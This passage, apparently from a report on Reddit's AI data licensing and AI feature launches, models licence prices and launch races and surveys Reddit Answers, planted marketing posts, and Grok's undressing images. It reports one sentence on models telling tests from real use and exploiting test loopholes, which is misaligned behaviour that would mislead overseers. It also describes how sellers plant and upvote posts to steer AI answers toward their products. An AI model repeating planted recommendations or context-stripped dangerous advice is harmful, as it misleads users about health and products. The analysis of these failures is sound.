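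Four of the entries are lawsuits rather than deals, including the *New York Times*'s against OpenAI, and the status of others is unclear. The paper acknowledges that its list favours large, English-language and American agreements. The list also stops in 2025. The count of six is good evidence that companies rarely announce a share for creators, but weaker evidence that they rarely pay one, since a platform might reward its contributors under a separate scheme that does not appear in any licence.

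The entries for five platforms show how differently companies treat similar stores of material:

| Platform | Buyers listed by Jia and colleagues | Disclosed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google, OpenAI | $60 million a year from Google |
| Stack Overflow | Google, OpenAI | None |
| Shutterstock | Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI in 2024, plus others | $25–50 million from each of these four |
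| X | Various licensees | $2.5 million a year |
| Meta | None | None |

Stack Overflow has the same two main customers as Reddit but is in a weaker position. Its posts carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them under conditions such as giving credit, so a buyer may doubt that it needs a separate contract. A buyer can also pay programmers to write replacement answers, and a computer can often test whether code works. The number of new questions fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, so Stack Overflow has less new material to offer at a renewal than Reddit.

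Shutterstock can license the same images to many buyers because they are a nonrival good. Besides the four large contracts of 2024, the study lists deals with LG, Meta and Nvidia. Each buyer gets images with descriptions, which are more convenient than images scraped from the web with uncertain ownership. The four contracts alone are worth $100–200 million, although most of their buyers also offer image generators that compete with Shutterstock for customers.

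Meta appears on the list only as a buyer, licensing images from Shutterstock and news from Reuters. It trains models on its own users' posts, so it has no licensee to supply or fee to lose, and it avoids strengthening a competitor. When somebody deletes a photograph from Instagram, Meta controls both the stored copy and the AI feature that might retrieve it, so it doesn't depend on another company to act on a notice. But no outside partner has a contractual right to ask how Meta handled the deletion. Pinterest makes a similar choice. The study uses "deal" very loosely when it lists Pinterest as receiving images from its own users, and its only source is Pinterest's privacy policy.

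### What sets the price

An AI company will pay no more for a licence than the posts are worth to it, and no more than its cheapest substitute costs. One substitute is scraping, or copying the posts without permission. Suppose, as an invented example, that scraping Reddit costs $5 million a year and carries a 20% yearly chance of a $200 million judgment. The expected cost is $45 million a year, so the company would pay up to that much for a licence to the same posts. If a court ruling raised the chance of losing to 40%, it would pay up to $85 million. If the courts approved scraping, it would pay up to $5 million plus the value to it of a reliable feed.

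Private data usually has an advantage in licensing because it is harder to copy before a sale. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but may have a copy once it has done so. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this problem the verification paradox, and it leads sellers of private data to show little before the sale. Reddit's posts have been public for years, so buyers can easily see their quality and copy them.

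AI developers can also hire people to write training material instead of licensing it. Mercor, which connects developers with experts who write specialised material, has annual revenue of about $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. By comparison, Reddit's entire non-advertising revenue was about $166 million over the four quarters to September 2026. Free public collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, also hold prices down.

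The data-sharing model of Taitler and colleagues shows how the possibility of hiring experts affects both companies. Let α be the fraction of its data that the content firm shares, at a price m for a full set, and x the amount that the AI company then buys from experts, who charge c for a full set. Each user wants one piece of information and goes to the content firm only if the AI company got it from neither source. The content firm's share of users is therefore:

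T = (1 − α)(1 − x)

If having all the users is worth 1 to either company, the content firm earns T + mα and the AI company earns (1 − T) − cx − mα. Buying from experts stops being worthwhile for the AI company once α reaches 1 − c. In the paper's worked example, c is 0.32, so this happens at 68%.

In that example m is −0.1, so the content firm pays. If m is +0.1 instead, the AI company pays. The content firm still shares 68%, keeps 32% of the users and collects 0.068 in fees, for a total of 0.388. The AI company attracts the other 68% and earns 0.68 minus the fee, or 0.612. Had the content firm shared nothing, the AI company would have earned 0.68 with expert data alone. The licence leaves it worse off, but it can't refuse, because the model uses a contract under which the buyer must take whatever the seller offers. The paper proves that, in this basic version, both companies gain from sharing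 only if the AI company pays nothing or receives money.

Google and OpenAI do pay Reddit, so the basic version of the paper's model must leave something out, probably the possibility that expert data can't fully replace the content firm's data. The extended version allows for this by adding a number γ between 0 and 1 for how much the two sources duplicate each other. The firm's share of users becomes 1 − α − x + γαx. The basic version sets γ at 1, which assumes that expert data can fully replace the firm's.

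When γ is 0.5 and the AI company pays the same price of +0.1, the content firm earns the most by sharing 60% of its data, and the AI company buys the remaining 40% from experts. The content firm keeps 12% of users and earns 0.18 including fees, compared with nothing if it doesn't share. The AI company earns 0.692, slightly more than the 0.68 it would get from experts alone, so both companies now prefer the licence.

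If the model is right, a platform can charge for material that hired experts can't reproduce. For Reddit, that is probably firsthand accounts of experiences such as a divorce or a year of a drug's side effects. In his letter in the draft filing, Huffman similarly promotes Reddit to investors as an archive of "real, timely, and relevant human conversation". He also mentions people who come to Reddit for advice about coming out or quitting drinking, whose accounts are among the most sensitive material on the site.

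### The scraping lawsuits

Reddit is trying to make copying without permission more expensive. It has sued Anthropic and, as Particle News reported in October 2025, Perplexity and three other companies. Reddit can't simply sue for copyright infringement, because contributors own the copyright in their posts and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence.

Reddit's case against Anthropic relies on claims under state law, including breach of its user agreement and unjust enrichment. Anthropic argues that these are copyright claims in substance. That argument could decide the case, because federal copyright law overrides state claims that merely duplicate it. Reddit's case against Perplexity and the scraping firms relies on a federal rule that forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted work. Reddit alleges that the defendants got past the protections on Google's search results. This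 theory avoids the question of who owns the posts, but it raises the question of whether Reddit can enforce barriers that Google built.

If Reddit loses in court, the price of a licence will fall towards what a convenient feed of posts is worth, and more companies will copy posts without agreeing to honour deletions. If it wins, AI companies will have to pay more or do without the posts. Those that sign a licence will have to honour deletions, but the ruling wouldn't require them to check whether the advice in the posts, about boilers for example, is right.

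## Whether competition pushes platforms to release AI features early

The longer a platform tests an AI feature, the more time a rival has to release something similar and win over users. Many people who study AI development worry that this pressure makes companies careless. There is also an economic argument that competition makes companies spend more on safety, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

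Deployment pressure is the gain a company expects from releasing a feature before it finishes testing it. A team that gives in to this pressure might release a feature after two weeks with four weeks of tests still to do. A team can also release after two weeks through ordinary fast development, completing all its tests because it hired more testers or built a simpler feature. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart by the release time alone.

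Platforms face some pressure to release AI features early even without rivals. Suppose an answer tool would add 2% to Reddit's advertising revenue of about $2.9 billion a year. Waiting three months for tests would then cost Reddit about $14.5 million. With rivals, Reddit would also lose revenue from any users who left during the wait. If 1% of its logged-in and app users switched permanently to a rival's tool, Reddit would lose at least $23 million every year. The pressure from competition therefore depends heavily on whether users who leave come back.

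### A launch game

An invented game illustrates how a rival can change a platform's decision. Two platforms are about to launch AI answer tools, and each can test its tool first or skip the tests and launch early. If both launch at the same time, early or late, each earns 10. If only one launches early, it earns 14 and its rival earns 5. An untested launch causes expected harm of 8, for example a 10% chance of harm worth 80. The platform bears a share s of this harm through compensation, fines and lost business, and other people bear the rest. Testing removes all of this harm.

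The table gives one platform's earnings, minus its share of the harm:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Platform tests | 10 | 5 |
| Platform skips tests | 14 − 8s | 10 − 8s |

If the rival tests, a platform that skips testing gains an extra 4 but loses 8s, so skipping is better when s is below 0.5. If the rival skips testing, a platform that tests falls behind and gives up 5, so skipping is better when s is below 0.625. Skipping is therefore the dominant choice (the best one whatever the rival does) when s is below 0.5, and testing is dominant when s is above 0.625.

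At a share of 0.25, both platforms skip their tests and earn 8 each. They would earn 10 each if both tested, so they would gain from an agreement to test, but each would then gain from breaking it. Their launches cause harm of 16 in total, of which users and third parties bear 12. The early launches bring the platforms nothing in return, because neither gets ahead. (Users might gain from having the tool sooner, which the game leaves out.)

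When the share is between 0.5 and 0.625, each platform does best by matching its rival. Both testing and both skipping are equilibria, meaning that neither platform gains by changing its choice alone. At a share of 0.55, each platform earns 10 if both test and 5.6 if both skip. A platform that thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to skip should skip too. In this range, a rumour about a rival's launch date could be enough to end testing at both companies, and a credible promise to test could restore it.

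These thresholds depend on how long a head start lasts. If rivals can copy a feature within weeks, a lone early launcher might earn 11 and its rival 9, and testing would be the dominant strategy whenever s is above 0.125. A rival can copy an answer box fairly easily, but it can't easily copy the archive of posts behind it.

They also depend on how good the tests are. If testing removes only half of the harm, it saves the platform at most 4, and skipping the tests is dominant at every share below 1. Unreliable tests therefore increase the pressure to release early. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because AI models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The report discusses general-purpose models, which platforms use to build their answer tools.

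### Races between AI developers

The launch game resembles, on a smaller scale, the race models that economists and AI researchers use for companies developing the most advanced AI. In a race model, a developer that moves faster is more likely to win a prize and more likely to cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three developers that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Developers that finish earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain.

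In Gan's main scenario, three racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule held all three to the same pace, set to best serve their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The developers go faster than this because each wants to beat the others to the prize, and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

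These figures are not evidence that competition has sped anyone up, because Gan assumes that the developers devote half of their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of competition so that they choose this amount. In effect, Gan attributes to competition whatever speed the rest of the model can't explain. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

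The model helps explain why one careful company may achieve little. When one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The result is harsher in the launch game. At a share of 0.25, a platform that tests alone cuts total harm from 16 to 8, but its own earnings fall from 8 to 5 and its rival still skips testing.

Gan also finds that the developers would slow to the common pace if they all published their findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. Platforms' AI features are somewhat closer to this situation than frontier models, since anyone can see and copy a feature after it launches. But platforms are more likely to be careless than Gan's developers, because a catastrophe in the model ruins every company. A platform's wrong answer about a boiler can flood someone's kitchen without harming the platform, unless the victim finds a way to make it pay.

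### An experiment with paired players

Race models assume that people respond to incentives in a certain way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption with people recruited online and analysed data from 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both chose whether to develop safely and advance 1 step, or develop unsafely and advance 1.5 steps.

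Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

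A winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The prize makes a small lead valuable. Two players who always choose safe for nine rounds earn 59 each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the split prize. If one of them chooses unsafe once, she wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, her risk of a setback is only 10%, and her expected earnings rise to about 99. But if both players in that group choose unsafe in every round, their expected earnings fall to about 7 each.

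Participants chose the unsafe option in an average of 64.0% of rounds in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% in the 60% group, and 56.4% in the 90% group. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but they found no real difference. They had also predicted that people's attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose the unsafe option, but they found no clear link.

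The lower rate of unsafe play in the two riskier groups is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to choose unsafe after their opponent had, just as platforms in the middle range of the launch game would copy their rivals. In one analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for general differences between pairs,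 so some of it may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less convincing. In one version of the analysis, when both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out each player's first choice. But among participants who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

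The experiment also doesn't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for the same rewards. The results transfer poorly to companies for other reasons too. The players risked a few pounds of their own winnings, and nobody outside the game could be hurt. In the terms of the launch game, they bore all of the harm, while a platform usually bears only part, which might make it more careless than they were. But a platform also has lawyers, advertisers and a reputation to protect for longer than the experiment's nine rounds, which might make it more careful.

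Players could see each other's choices after every round, whereas a platform can see that a rival has launched a feature but rarely which tests the rival ran. The platform may therefore wrongly conclude that a fast rival skipped tests, and skip its own in response.

### When rivalry rewards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a different decision and reaches a more hopeful result. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms, which use it to make their products more cheaply. The AI model sometimes causes accidents, such as bad advice or abusive replies, that cost the firms money. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over fees. Each firm can add its own safety training before it competes for customers.

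Suppose that doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents. A firm then does best with

K = √(Ab/λ)

where K is the amount of data behind its model, b is the accident cost that safety data can reduce, and λ is the price of data. The remaining term, A, measures how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise. Competition affects safety through A. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are only a transfer.

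We apply Tsoy's formulas to three invented markets. In the table, 100 is the amount of safety data that a firm without rivals would choose. In the competitive markets, the products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1).

| Market | Each firm decides alone | Best for joint profit | Best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms without rivals | 100 | 100 | 122 |
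| Two competing firms | 92 | 80 | 106 |
| Five competing firms | 76 | 50 | 79 |

In Tsoy's model, competition raises safety investment in the sense that two competing firms each invest 92, although they would make more money if they agreed to invest 80. With five firms, the difference is larger. But each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, because it sells less and so gains less from lower costs. Competing firms are therefore more careful than a cartel would be, but less careful than a firm with no rivals. In these examples, they also invest less than would be best for them and their customers together, even though that calculation leaves out direct harm to customers.

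The provider has a weaker reason to invest in safety because it pays nothing when an accident happens at one of the firms and benefits from safety only through higher fees. If it captures half of the value in bargaining, and the returns on its own safety data diminish at a plausible rate, it may invest only a quarter of what would maximize joint profit. Customers get a less safe product when the firms add no safety training themselves. Otherwise, the firms make up for whatever the provider leaves out, though at a higher cost.

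Tsoy's model differs from a race model mainly because it has no launch date. More safety data costs money but never delays a product, so a firm can't get ahead by skipping it. The firm also bears some of the cost of accidents from the start. If it bore only half as much of that cost, it would use about 29% less safety data. The model also assumes that the firms are alike, that access to AI doesn't let one firm drive the others out, and that accidents are never catastrophic.

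Both kinds of model can apply to the same company. Competition may encourage a platform to release an answer tool before it finishes testing. After launch, competition may encourage the platform to keep improving the tool, as in Tsoy's model. Reddit Answers fits the supply chain only partly, because Google supplies its AI model and also competes with Reddit for people's questions. A provider that competes with its customer has less reason to make the customer's product safer, and Tsoy leaves out this conflict.

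### Two falls in Reddit's share price

Investors have put Reddit under pressure. Its shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026, the steepest one-day drop since the company went public, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg report published on 3 August. Reddit had just announced a 61% rise in quarterly revenue and a forecast for the next quarter that beat analysts' expectations. The report attributed the fall to the lack of the new data licences some analysts had hoped for. Analysts also worried about user growth and unreliable traffic from Google.

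Reddit's shares fell another 29% on 30 October, according to a CNBC story relayed in Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026). This time growth had slowed and the sales forecast was below expectations. Huffman blamed AI for the loss of visits from Google, and analysts worried about the plan to make people log in. US daily users had fallen 5% in a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). The loss is serious because Reddit earns almost 80% of its revenue in the United States.

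It is hard to tell how much any one piece of news contributed to either fall, because Reddit announced everything at once and reporters inferred the reasons afterwards. Other companies' shares also fell in late October. Pinterest dropped after weak sales and forecasts, according to the German report *KI-Schock* (2026), and prices shown beside FinancialContent's *Why Reddit (RDDT) stock is trading lower today* (2026) included steep losses at the chipmakers Intel and AMD. A wider fall in technology shares may have made Reddit's worse.

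None of these accounts attributes the falls in Reddit's share price to launching an AI feature too late. Investors wanted licence income in July and were worried about traffic in October. A platform could respond to either concern by rushing out an answer tool, but it could also sign a licence or improve its app. After the first fall, Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, declined to hurry the licence negotiations. "We want to be very thoughtful here on how to maximise value," she told Bloomberg. Wong was talking about money rather than safety, but her answer suggests that a falling share price doesn't always make a company act quickly.

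Reddit can also afford to test its products. Wong said that the company had generated $1 billion in free cash over 12 months, so even a $10 million testing programme would use 1% of it. If Reddit cuts tests short, it is more likely because of the time they take than the money they cost.

### How Reddit and others have launched AI features

Direct evidence that competitive pressure lowered safety would be, for example, an internal memo in which a company moved a launch forward after a rival's announcement and listed the tests still to be done. A comparison could also help, for instance if it showed that features with a rival had received less testing than similar features without one. Executives' public statements rarely contain such detail.

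Reddit first offered Answers to a limited group of US users in December 2024. In Reddit's *RDDT Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives described building it into the main search, making it more visible in conversations and extending it to other languages. They presented this as progress towards "a single great search experience", without giving test results or launch criteria. According to The Desk (2025), Huffman told shareholders that AI initiatives had given Reddit more ways to make money, and the shares rose after those earnings results.

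Reddit therefore had a commercial reason to expand Answers quickly, but the sequence of events doesn't show that it did so too soon. The two large share-price falls came at least nine months later, so they can't have caused the decision. Reddit may have felt some pressure because it had already lost some search traffic earlier in 2025, after Google changed its rankings. But a cautious company would also extend a tool over ten months.

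A limited release of this kind can weaken the conflict between speed and safety. Suppose a platform in the launch game could release its tool early to 5% of users, which would cut the expected harm from 8 to 0.4 and keep half the advantage of being first. If its rival tests, the platform would earn 12 − 0.4s, where s is the share of the harm it bears. This is better than testing first at any share, and better than a full early launch if the share is above about 26%. A small release is a poor substitute for testing when one failure can do great damage, as when an image tool produces a sexualized picture that other people then copy.

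Machine translation is another AI feature that Reddit expanded quickly. By late 2025 it covered 30 languages, and executives called it a major source of new users outside the United States. A year later, Huffman named lower Google rankings for machine-translated pages as one possible cause of the fall in traffic, which was mainly in other countries, EconoTimes reports. Reddit may have expanded translation faster than its quality justified, or Google may have changed its policy. A bad translation can also be dangerous, for example if it changes an instruction to close a valve into one to open it, but a lower search ranking is not evidence that this happened.

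Competition can also give a platform a reason to hold back. EMARKETER reports that Huffman told investors in July 2026, "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit." Reddit does sell its posts to companies that make summaries, and it produces summaries itself. But if human conversation sets Reddit apart from Google, pushing Answers too hard would make Reddit easier to replace.

Other companies have delayed, limited or withdrawn AI products, often because of outside objections. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in the European Union after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It released a more limited version there in March 2025. Meta accepted this nine-month delay even though rivals' chatbots were available in Europe throughout. The case is good evidence that a regulator can outweigh the pressure to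 deploy, but weaker evidence about testing, since the dispute was over the use of people's posts.

Companies can release AI products too early without much pressure from rivals. In November 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, three days after releasing it, because users had shown that it produced convincing nonsense. Meta evidently released it before finding out how people would react, even though ChatGPT had not yet appeared and there was little commercial competition.

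Google's AI Overviews look more like a feature that competition rushed. Google introduced them to all American users in May 2024, when chatbots were threatening its search business. Within about two weeks, after one included advice from a forum joke to put glue on pizza, Google had limited their use of forum posts in answers that could mislead people. However, Google had tested an earlier version with volunteers for a year. More time might not have caught the problem unless the testers had asked the kinds of questions that bring up forum jokes.

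Reddit's plan to make visitors log in is a useful comparison with AI features because the company made it under heavy pressure. Reddit intends to try the change in one or more countries outside the United States before deciding on a worldwide version, and has warned that it could reduce the number of users. If the change goes wrong, Reddit loses visitors and advertising revenue, so it has a strong reason to test it carefully. It has less reason to take that care with an answer tool whose mistakes mostly hurt other people.

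## How AI features built on user content fail

AI features built on user content fail in three main ways. A feature can present a joke or personal story as advice by leaving out the replies and rules that surrounded it. Outsiders can plant posts to steer the answers. A feature can also alter or expose material that people posted about themselves. Platforms have more reason to prevent some of these failures than others.

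### How a story turns into advice

Suppose a man writes in a home-repair forum that he hit his boiler with a hammer and it has worked ever since. The comment gets 900 votes because it is funny. A heating engineer replies that a blow can crack the heat exchanger and cause a carbon monoxide leak, and a moderator posts an official reminder to call a professional about gas. Anyone who opens the thread can see all three comments.

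An answer tool searches for threads that match a question, selects a few comments, and has a model rewrite them as a single text. The tool may select the hammer comment because it has many votes and leave out the other two. The user might then read that tapping the boiler can help.

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) measured these steps in Reddit Answers. They took a year of posts from 20 advice and support communities, used a language model to turn 10,000 of them into short questions, and submitted each question to Answers three times. They then collected the 14.68 million comments in the threads behind the 30,000 answers and compared the comments that Answers used with the rest.

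| | Comments that Answers used | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank by votes within the thread (100 is highest) | 91 | 45 for comments it passed over |
| Direct replies to the original post | 92% | 53% of all comments |
| Median time after the original post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours for the other comments |
| Vote score of zero or below | 0.5% | 5.1% of all comments |

Someone correcting a comment usually replies to it, so a tool that takes 92% of its comments from the top level will miss many corrections. For comments that moderators had marked as official, the odds of selection were about 1% of those for similar comments in the same thread. Many of these are routine notices that nobody would want in an answer, but moderators use the same mark for warnings. The study can't prove that votes caused the selection, because comments that answer a question well may also attract votes. But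 the link between votes and selection was almost the same when the researchers compared only direct replies to the original post.

A typical answer combined posts from about seven communities, and only about one post in six came from the community where someone first asked the question. A forum's rule against giving drug doses therefore offers little protection, because the answer can include a dose posted in another forum.

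Rewriting then removes the signs that a claim is one person's experience. "I", "me" and similar words made up 3.3% of the words in the comments that Answers quoted, but only 0.06% of the words in its own text. Answers does link to the comments it quotes, so a careful reader can recover the context.

Google's glue-on-pizza answer of May 2024 was an early example of an AI feature repeating user content without its context. In October 2025, Reddit's own tool made a similar mistake with more dangerous material.

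### Heroin and kratom on Reddit Answers

In October 2025 a healthcare worker was reading a thread in r/FamilyMedicine, a medical subreddit, on Reddit's mobile app. Below the thread, the app displayed "Related Answers" links to Reddit Answers, its AI-powered answer feature. One answer, "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. Kratom is a plant extract that the US Food and Drug Administration warns can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. The first post cited in the answer urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, according to the worker's account in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025).

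The worker then asked Answers about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services. Another relied on a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain. Asked about fever in newborns, Answers mixed dangerous advice with correct steps, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*.

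The person who wrote about heroin may have been sincere. In the original thread, readers could see that the post was one stranger's story and question it. When the app shows such advice under a thread in a medical forum, readers may think the forum endorses it. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine put a notice at the top of their page saying, "We do NOT and CANNOT endorse Reddit Answers at this time."

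Only Reddit could remove its Answers feature. Engadget reported that moderators could not switch it off in their communities or flag a dangerous answer. They could delete bad posts in their own subreddits, but Answers could still draw on posts from other subreddits, where they had no authority.

Reddit acted within days, after moderators complained and 404 Media asked questions. It said the app would no longer show related answers on sensitive topics next to posts. It did not tell Engadget which topics it meant, and it did not give moderators a way to turn the feature off.

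The change affected where answers appeared, but people could still ask Answers about their health. In the 2026 audit by Goyal and colleagues, 3,000 of the 10,000 questions came from six communities that deal with physical or mental health. Answers refused about 106 questions in total, so it must have answered at least 96% of the health questions.

Reddit later gave moderators control over a different AI tool, Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether posts break a community's rules. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that moderators choose whether to use the tool and whether it flags posts or removes them.

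Reddit could have found the problem in Answers with a small test. If 1% of answers to health questions are dangerous, a nurse who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. The healthcare worker apparently found the problem after only a few questions.

Testers would also have to repeat their questions, because the answers vary. When Goyal and colleagues submitted the same question twice, Answers used exactly the same posts 42% of the time for questions from large communities and 25% of the time for those from small ones. If a question brings up the heroin post one time in three, a single test will miss it 67% of the time, but five tests will all miss it 13% of the time. Testers can't cover everything people might ask, but checking what the app shows under threads in medical subreddits is a much smaller job.

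### Planted posts

A seller who wants AI answers to recommend its product can have one account post a question that customers often ask, another quickly recommend the product, and several more vote for the recommendation. An answer tool then finds the thread and rewrites the comment without the username, whose posting history might have given the seller away. Marketers call this answer engine optimization. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* contrasts it with older search marketing, in which marketers tried to get a page ranked so that people would click on it.

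Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a seller can easily write the kind of comment Answers tends to select, though they didn't look for planted posts. Besides early comments with many votes, Answers favoured long and formal ones, and a link more than doubled a comment's odds of selection. The author's karma, a score based on past votes, made no clear difference overall. Answers was also more likely to find a post when few others in the community matched the question equally well. This gives sellers of obscure products an advantage, because few honest posts compete with theirs.

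In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported on r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their posts. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that people take for purposes such as building muscle or losing weight, and some of those on sale are grey-market products.

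PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* reports that the moderators also faced a surge of genuine interest in peptides, which presumably made the planted posts harder to spot. According to TechSpot, the moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone treatments and moved the discussion to weekly threads. This makes the posts easier to check, but someone who has a bad reaction to a peptide can't start a thread to warn others. Sellers can also move to another subreddit, since AI answers draw on many of them.

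The moderators' account is good evidence that sellers are trying to steer AI answers, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, two OpenAI models, with web search, only 18 of the 4,932 citations were to Reddit. Both models are now old, and the researchers used them through a developer interface. Other products rely on Reddit much more, including Google's AI Overviews, which cited it more than any other site in Profound's 2024–25 figures. The effect of planting posts on Reddit may therefore vary greatly between AI products.

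Reddit moderators can act only within their own subreddits. Reddit can compare accounts and voting patterns across the whole site, and an AI company can see which posts its answers rely on. Reddit could test its own tool, Reddit Answers, by adding posts about a fictitious supplement to a private copy of its archive and counting how many it takes before the tool recommends the product. A good result wouldn't stay valid for long, because sellers would change their methods.

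Detecting planted posts is difficult even with a good tool. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are planted, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest posts. It would flag 900 planted posts and 9,990 honest ones. If Reddit deleted everything the detector flagged, it would remove about 11 honest posts for every planted one.

The moderators of r/biohackers acted because their forum's quality was suffering. 404 Media's *AI is poisoning Reddit to promote products and game Google* describes how marketers were already planting posts on Reddit to rank well in Google's ordinary results, sometimes using AI and bought accounts. By July 2026, Reddit was using its own AI against AI-written marketing, according to *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

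### Photographs turned against the people in them

An AI feature can also let users turn people's own posts against them. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X that users can address like any other. In late 2025, someone who saw a woman's photograph on X could, without involving her, ask Grok to undress her in it. Grok passed the photograph and the request to an image model, which produced an altered picture that could then spread on X. Apps that undress people in photographs already existed, but users had to find one, upload a picture and share the result, whereas on X they only had to write a short request.

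Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the pictures started from ordinary photographs people had posted online. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. These figures don't measure how many of them had agreed to the pictures.

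Some of the pictures sexualized children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that there were at least 23,000 of these. The group extrapolated the figure from a sample.

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). The restriction came about three weeks after the start of the period AI Forensics studied, and ten days after Ofcom first contacted X. Press coverage was also growing, so it is hard to say how much of the change Ofcom caused.

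The restriction did not end the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform in June. A company can do well at removing old images but neglect to block new ones, or the reverse.

Official investigations have so far reached different stages:

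- In Canada, the privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that the Grok deepfakes violated federal privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). Junet (2026), in *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés*, reports that the investigation faulted X and xAI for launching the tool without sufficient safeguards or an adequate assessment.
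- In the United Kingdom, the case was still open in October 2026, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and had reached no findings.
- In the European Union, the Commission's investigation was still pending in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week.

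X and xAI could have stopped the feature at any time. They could easily have tested it by having a few employees upload photographs of themselves and type the requests that users later typed. Most countries forbid making sexual images of children even for a test. But a rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph would cover children too, and testers can check it with consenting adults. The filter could be crude, since a false alarm would only block an edit of a beach photograph. Reddit has to be more careful when it filters planted posts, because its false alarms delete what honest people wrote.

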